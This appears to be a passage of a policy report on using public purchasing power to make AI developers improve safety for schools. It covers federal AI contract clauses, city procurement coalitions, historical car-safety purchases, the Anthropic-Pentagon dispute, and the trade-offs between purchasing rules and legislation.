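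Developers may care more about their reputation than about a district's fees. They can survive losing the fees, but a well-documented failure with children could bring lawsuits, new laws and worried corporate customers. This gives a consortium that publishes test results more influence than its spending would suggest, though how much depends on the findings. A company would have to respond to a finding that its model gave 12 of 300 simulated children advice on hurting themselves, but districts' complaints about a contract would attract little attention.

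### What the federal government requires

The US government buys on a scale no school consortium can match, and it has started to set conditions for AI models themselves. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", which call for truthful answers and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to carry out the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy.

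An agency must ask for a model's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. A general email inbox meets the reporting requirement, and large developers already publish most of the other items. An agency can ask for more, including the results of bias tests and the instructions a vendor adds to the model. It should also make the requirements a condition of payment, so that it can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

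Vought's rules spread quickly through the government. For example, the Department of Energy (2026) made them mandatory for its own purchases. But they expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them, and they don't apply to national security systems.

Vought acknowledges that when an agency buys through a reseller, the information it can get depends on whether the developer cooperates, a problem schools also know well.

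#### The new contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, adopted a more demanding clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describe its main requirements. A contractor must:

- use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to give accurate, objective answers and admit uncertainty
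- tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers worse
- report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

The government may test the model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and suspend its use at any time.

The clause that federal contractors already have to accept gives school districts two useful precedents. It covers AI in document and productivity tools, which the teachers' union standard probably excludes, and it requires notice when safeguards get weaker, even if the product's name and features stay the same. A district can cite the clause when it asks Microsoft for either term.

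The word "train" means the clause covers how companies build models as well as how they deliver them. But "reasonable efforts" is a weak duty, and a company that sells another firm's model can only configure it. The clause also sets no minimum safety standard. Seven days' notice lets an agency react to a weaker model, but a school would want to test the new version before pupils use it.

#### Which developers the clause reaches

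The June draft would have applied throughout the supply chain, including to developers with no direct government contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Nvidia, which makes AI chips and models, objected that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause largely takes that approach, requiring contractors to pass its terms only to subcontractors that handle government data.

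If a contractor sends prompts to a developer's servers, the developer handles the data, so the terms should apply to the developer. If the contractor runs a published model on its own machines, the developer never sees the data, so the terms probably bind only the contractor. That limit makes sense for privacy but less sense for behavior, because a model with a dangerous tendency has it wherever it runs.

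School contracts could treat data and model behavior separately. Duties about data could apply to any company that receives the data, while the vendor would have to test the model's behavior no matter who built or hosts the model.

#### Whether the rules changed any models

The best evidence that federal purchasing affected how developers test their models comes from tests for political bias. In October 2025, less than three months after the president's order, OpenAI published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. A month later, Anthropic published one that compares a model's answers to requests for help with opposing political views. Both companies tested the models that ordinary customers use.

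The timing is consistent with the order having influenced both companies, but they had other reasons to study bias and had worked on it before the order. Anthropic may also have influenced the government. Vought's December memo gives paired political questions as an example of a good test, a method that Anthropic had published the month before.

Even so, the episode suggests that developers may test their general models for a behavior if a large buyer makes it important and somebody proposes a way to measure it. To influence developers this way, a school consortium could publish the method and scoring rules of its self-harm test, but not the test messages.

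A June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary process for testing the most powerful models before release, rather than relying on government purchasing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify, then ask developers for up to 30 days of early access. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order rules out treating the process as a license. The tests don't cover how a model talks to children, and schools couldn't see the classified results.

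Another voluntary arrangement may be more useful to schools. On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but courts can't enforce a moral obligation. A consortium could, however, make sharing a summary of the auditor's findings a contractual condition of sale.

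### How cities buy AI

Local governments have the same problem as school districts, with many separate buyers facing a few large suppliers. In November 2023, San José, California, launched the GovAI Coalition to share policies and contract terms. Hundreds of public agencies have joined.

The coalition's best-known tool is a fact sheet for vendors, modeled on a nutrition label. The vendor describes the system's purpose, its training and test data, how well it performs, any known bias, the conditions in which it works badly, and how the vendor updates it. A city can attach the completed form to a contract and hold the vendor to it.

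The question about bad conditions is particularly useful. A company that has tested its product can answer it easily, and a blank answer is also informative to the buyer. But the form is an attestation and sets no minimum performance. A small vendor may also have little to add to what the developer has published about the model. The coalition has made it easier to ask questions, but there is no clear evidence yet that the answers have led a developer to change a model.

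#### Interviews in seven cities

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversaw AI purchases in seven US cities. They found that purchasing rules and habits that predate AI largely determined which tools a city bought and who had a say in the decision.

Cities often acquired AI without a competitive tender. Departments could use small purchases, free trials or existing contracts, which skipped the stage at which staff would normally ask about risk. Employees also had trouble getting vendors to explain their systems. Some cities had added AI reviews, but reviews tied to formal bidding don't cover tools acquired in other ways.

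Nineteen interviews can't show how often this happens across the country, but the accounts match what is known about schools, where many AI purchases are too small for a formal RFP. They also suggest that a buyer should tie its AI conditions to how a product is used, whatever its price, since a free chatbot can harm a child as easily as an expensive one.

#### Requests for records

*Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018) tested what governments knew about software they were already using. Brauneis and Goodman sent 42 public records requests to agencies in 23 states, asking about six programs that predict things such as which defendants are likely to miss court.

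Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, provided both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Some agencies had never created useful records, some hadn't insisted that vendors disclose enough, and some vendors claimed trade secrets.

These programs were much simpler than today's language models, so full disclosure was at least possible, but most of the agencies couldn't provide it. A buyer has to obtain the right to evidence before signing, because otherwise it may have nothing to hand over when a parent asks.

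### When the government bought safer cars

American car safety is an encouraging example for buyers who want to change a whole industry. In 1964, Congress told the General Services Administration (GSA) to set safety standards for the cars the government bought. GSA published 17 standards the next year, for 1967 models. They covered features such as padded dashboards, seat belt anchors, and steering columns less likely to crush the driver's chest.

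The government bought less than 1% of new American cars, yet carmakers also started fitting several of the features to ordinary cars, some of them in the 1966 model year. In 1966, Congress passed a law that allowed regulators to set safety standards for all new cars and required them to base the first ones on existing standards. The regulators borrowed heavily from GSA's list.

GSA did something similar with airbags. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the 1970s and then gave up on them. In the mid-1980s, GSA bought 5,000 Ford Tempos with a driver's airbag. That was about one in every 2,000 new cars sold in the country in 1985, but it was enough to get Ford to produce cars with airbags. In 1984, the Department of Transportation required carmakers to phase in either airbags or automatic seat belts. A 1991 law made airbags compulsory in new cars and light trucks by the late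 1990s.

These purchases had several advantages:

- **The buyer could measure the feature.** An engineer could crash a car and record how far the steering column moved.
- **The order justified production.** Five thousand cars were a tiny part of the market but a large order for airbags.
- **Law finished the job.** Government purchases showed that the features were practical, and regulation then required them from companies that had ignored the buyer.

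It isn't clear how much the purchases achieved on their own. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* had caused a public outcry about car safety in the months before the 1966 law, and the government was fighting over an airbag rule before it ordered the Tempos. Some of these improvements would probably have come anyway, perhaps later.

Making a separate version for one group of buyers costs much less with AI than with cars, which weakens school buyers' influence over what other customers get. Building two kinds of steering column is expensive, so a carmaker may prefer to put the safer one in every car. An AI developer can give schools a safer version at almost no cost by adding a page of instructions, and leave everyone else with the old one. Retraining the model would give everyone the improvement, but the developer has less need to do it.

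The history still gives some reason to think schools might influence developers, even though education accounts for 1% of revenue. A small buyer can matter if it specifies a measurable feature that companies know how to build, especially when regulators are ready to adopt the same standard.

### When the buyer wants fewer limits

A powerful customer can also push a developer to remove safety limits. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

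After Anthropic refused to give way, the government labeled it a supply chain risk in February 2026 and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The label rested on two separate legal grounds, and courts have since split over it. In August, a California judge called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and that Anthropic was considering a further challenge.

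The dispute also overlapped with the drafting of GSA's clause. The law firm Baker Botts warned that an early draft gave the government a license to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode vendors' safety policies. GSA dropped that license in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $14 billion a year when its dispute with the Pentagon began, so the full $200 million at stake would have been only about 1.4% of a year's revenue. A developer that can refuse the Pentagon over a principle can also refuse a school consortium. That should concern schools that want new safeguards, but it also means a developer can keep its existing safeguards when a customer wants them removed.

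A school buyer negotiating control over a product should seek the right to adjust what pupils can study, for example so that a history class can discuss violence. A right to change every safety setting would be too broad, because it would also let the school switch off the product's response to a pupil in crisis.

### Purchasing or legislation

#### The fastest available rule

The Federation of American Scientists calls statewide purchasing rules the "most feasible and immediate way to reduce risk" from AI in schools. Its proposal would have states sort products by risk, require a review before purchase, and write contract terms for every district. Before signing a contract for a high-risk system, a district would also have to publish an assessment of possible harms, with a short summary for parents.

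A single district can move quickly by adding a condition to the next contract it signs, but rules for many buyers take longer. The federal government took almost 15 months to get from the president's order to GSA's final clause, and it still plans a formal rulemaking. California's student privacy bill, AB 1159, took only a few months more, passing in about a year and a half.

The proposal's high-risk category, which gets the strictest review, might also leave out AI tutors that only chat about homework. It mainly covers systems that influence decisions about pupils, such as those on discipline, grading and special education, though it also includes software that monitors mental health. A state that adopts the proposal should add to the category any product that holds open-ended conversations with children.

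Districts would learn more about the underlying model from the proposed disclosures, and they could refuse the worst products. But the purchasing rules would not require a developer to change the chatbot it offers to the public.

#### A stopgap until legislation

The teachers' union treats its agreements with AI companies as a first step toward legislation. The history of car safety supports this view, because the government's purchases gave regulators tested standards to copy, and regulation then extended those standards to every car buyer.

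Legislation has an even clearer advantage with AI, because it can cover the chatbots students use at home, as California's new law on companion chatbots does. A district can't get that coverage by negotiating terms for its own accounts.

But a law written before anybody knows how to measure a problem can be vague or soon out of date. GSA's demand for unbiased AI shows the risk. GSA removed most of that language, and Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes reflected how "unworkable" the demand was, both technically and contractually. GSA kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said people could understand very differently.

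Schools could help lawmakers avoid this by trying out precise requirements first. If 500 districts use a self-harm test for a year, legislators will know how often good products fail it, how much it costs and which rules vendors try to get around.

A stopgap can also delay legislation. The September accord leaves legislation for a later date, when it "may make sense", and companies that have signed a voluntary agreement can argue that a law is no longer urgent. School buyers could guard against this by giving their own standard an expiry date and sending the results to legislators before that date.

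#### Paperwork that favors large firms

Contractors have good grounds to complain about paperwork. Baker Botts imagined a 200-person company that sells document software to the government. Under GSA's early draft, the company would have to certify that its AI supplier followed every rule, even though it bought the model under click-through terms it couldn't negotiate. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, raised similar concerns about disproportionate burdens and about duties that developers of downloadable models couldn't carry out.

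The final clause reduces this problem, but a contractor must still collect statements from its subcontractors and document its "best efforts" to vet them, which is easier for a large company than for a startup.

However, large firms don't always welcome such rules. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir all objected to GSA's June draft. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it. These companies would have had less reason to object if the rules had simply protected them from competition.

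The criticism applies most to requirements that produce documents without showing how a product behaves. Testing costs money too, but small firms don't have to do all of it. The developer could pay for an independent test of its model once and give the results to every company that builds on it. Each vendor would test only what it had added, such as its instructions, filters and alerts. The consortium would run a short final check on the finished tutor.
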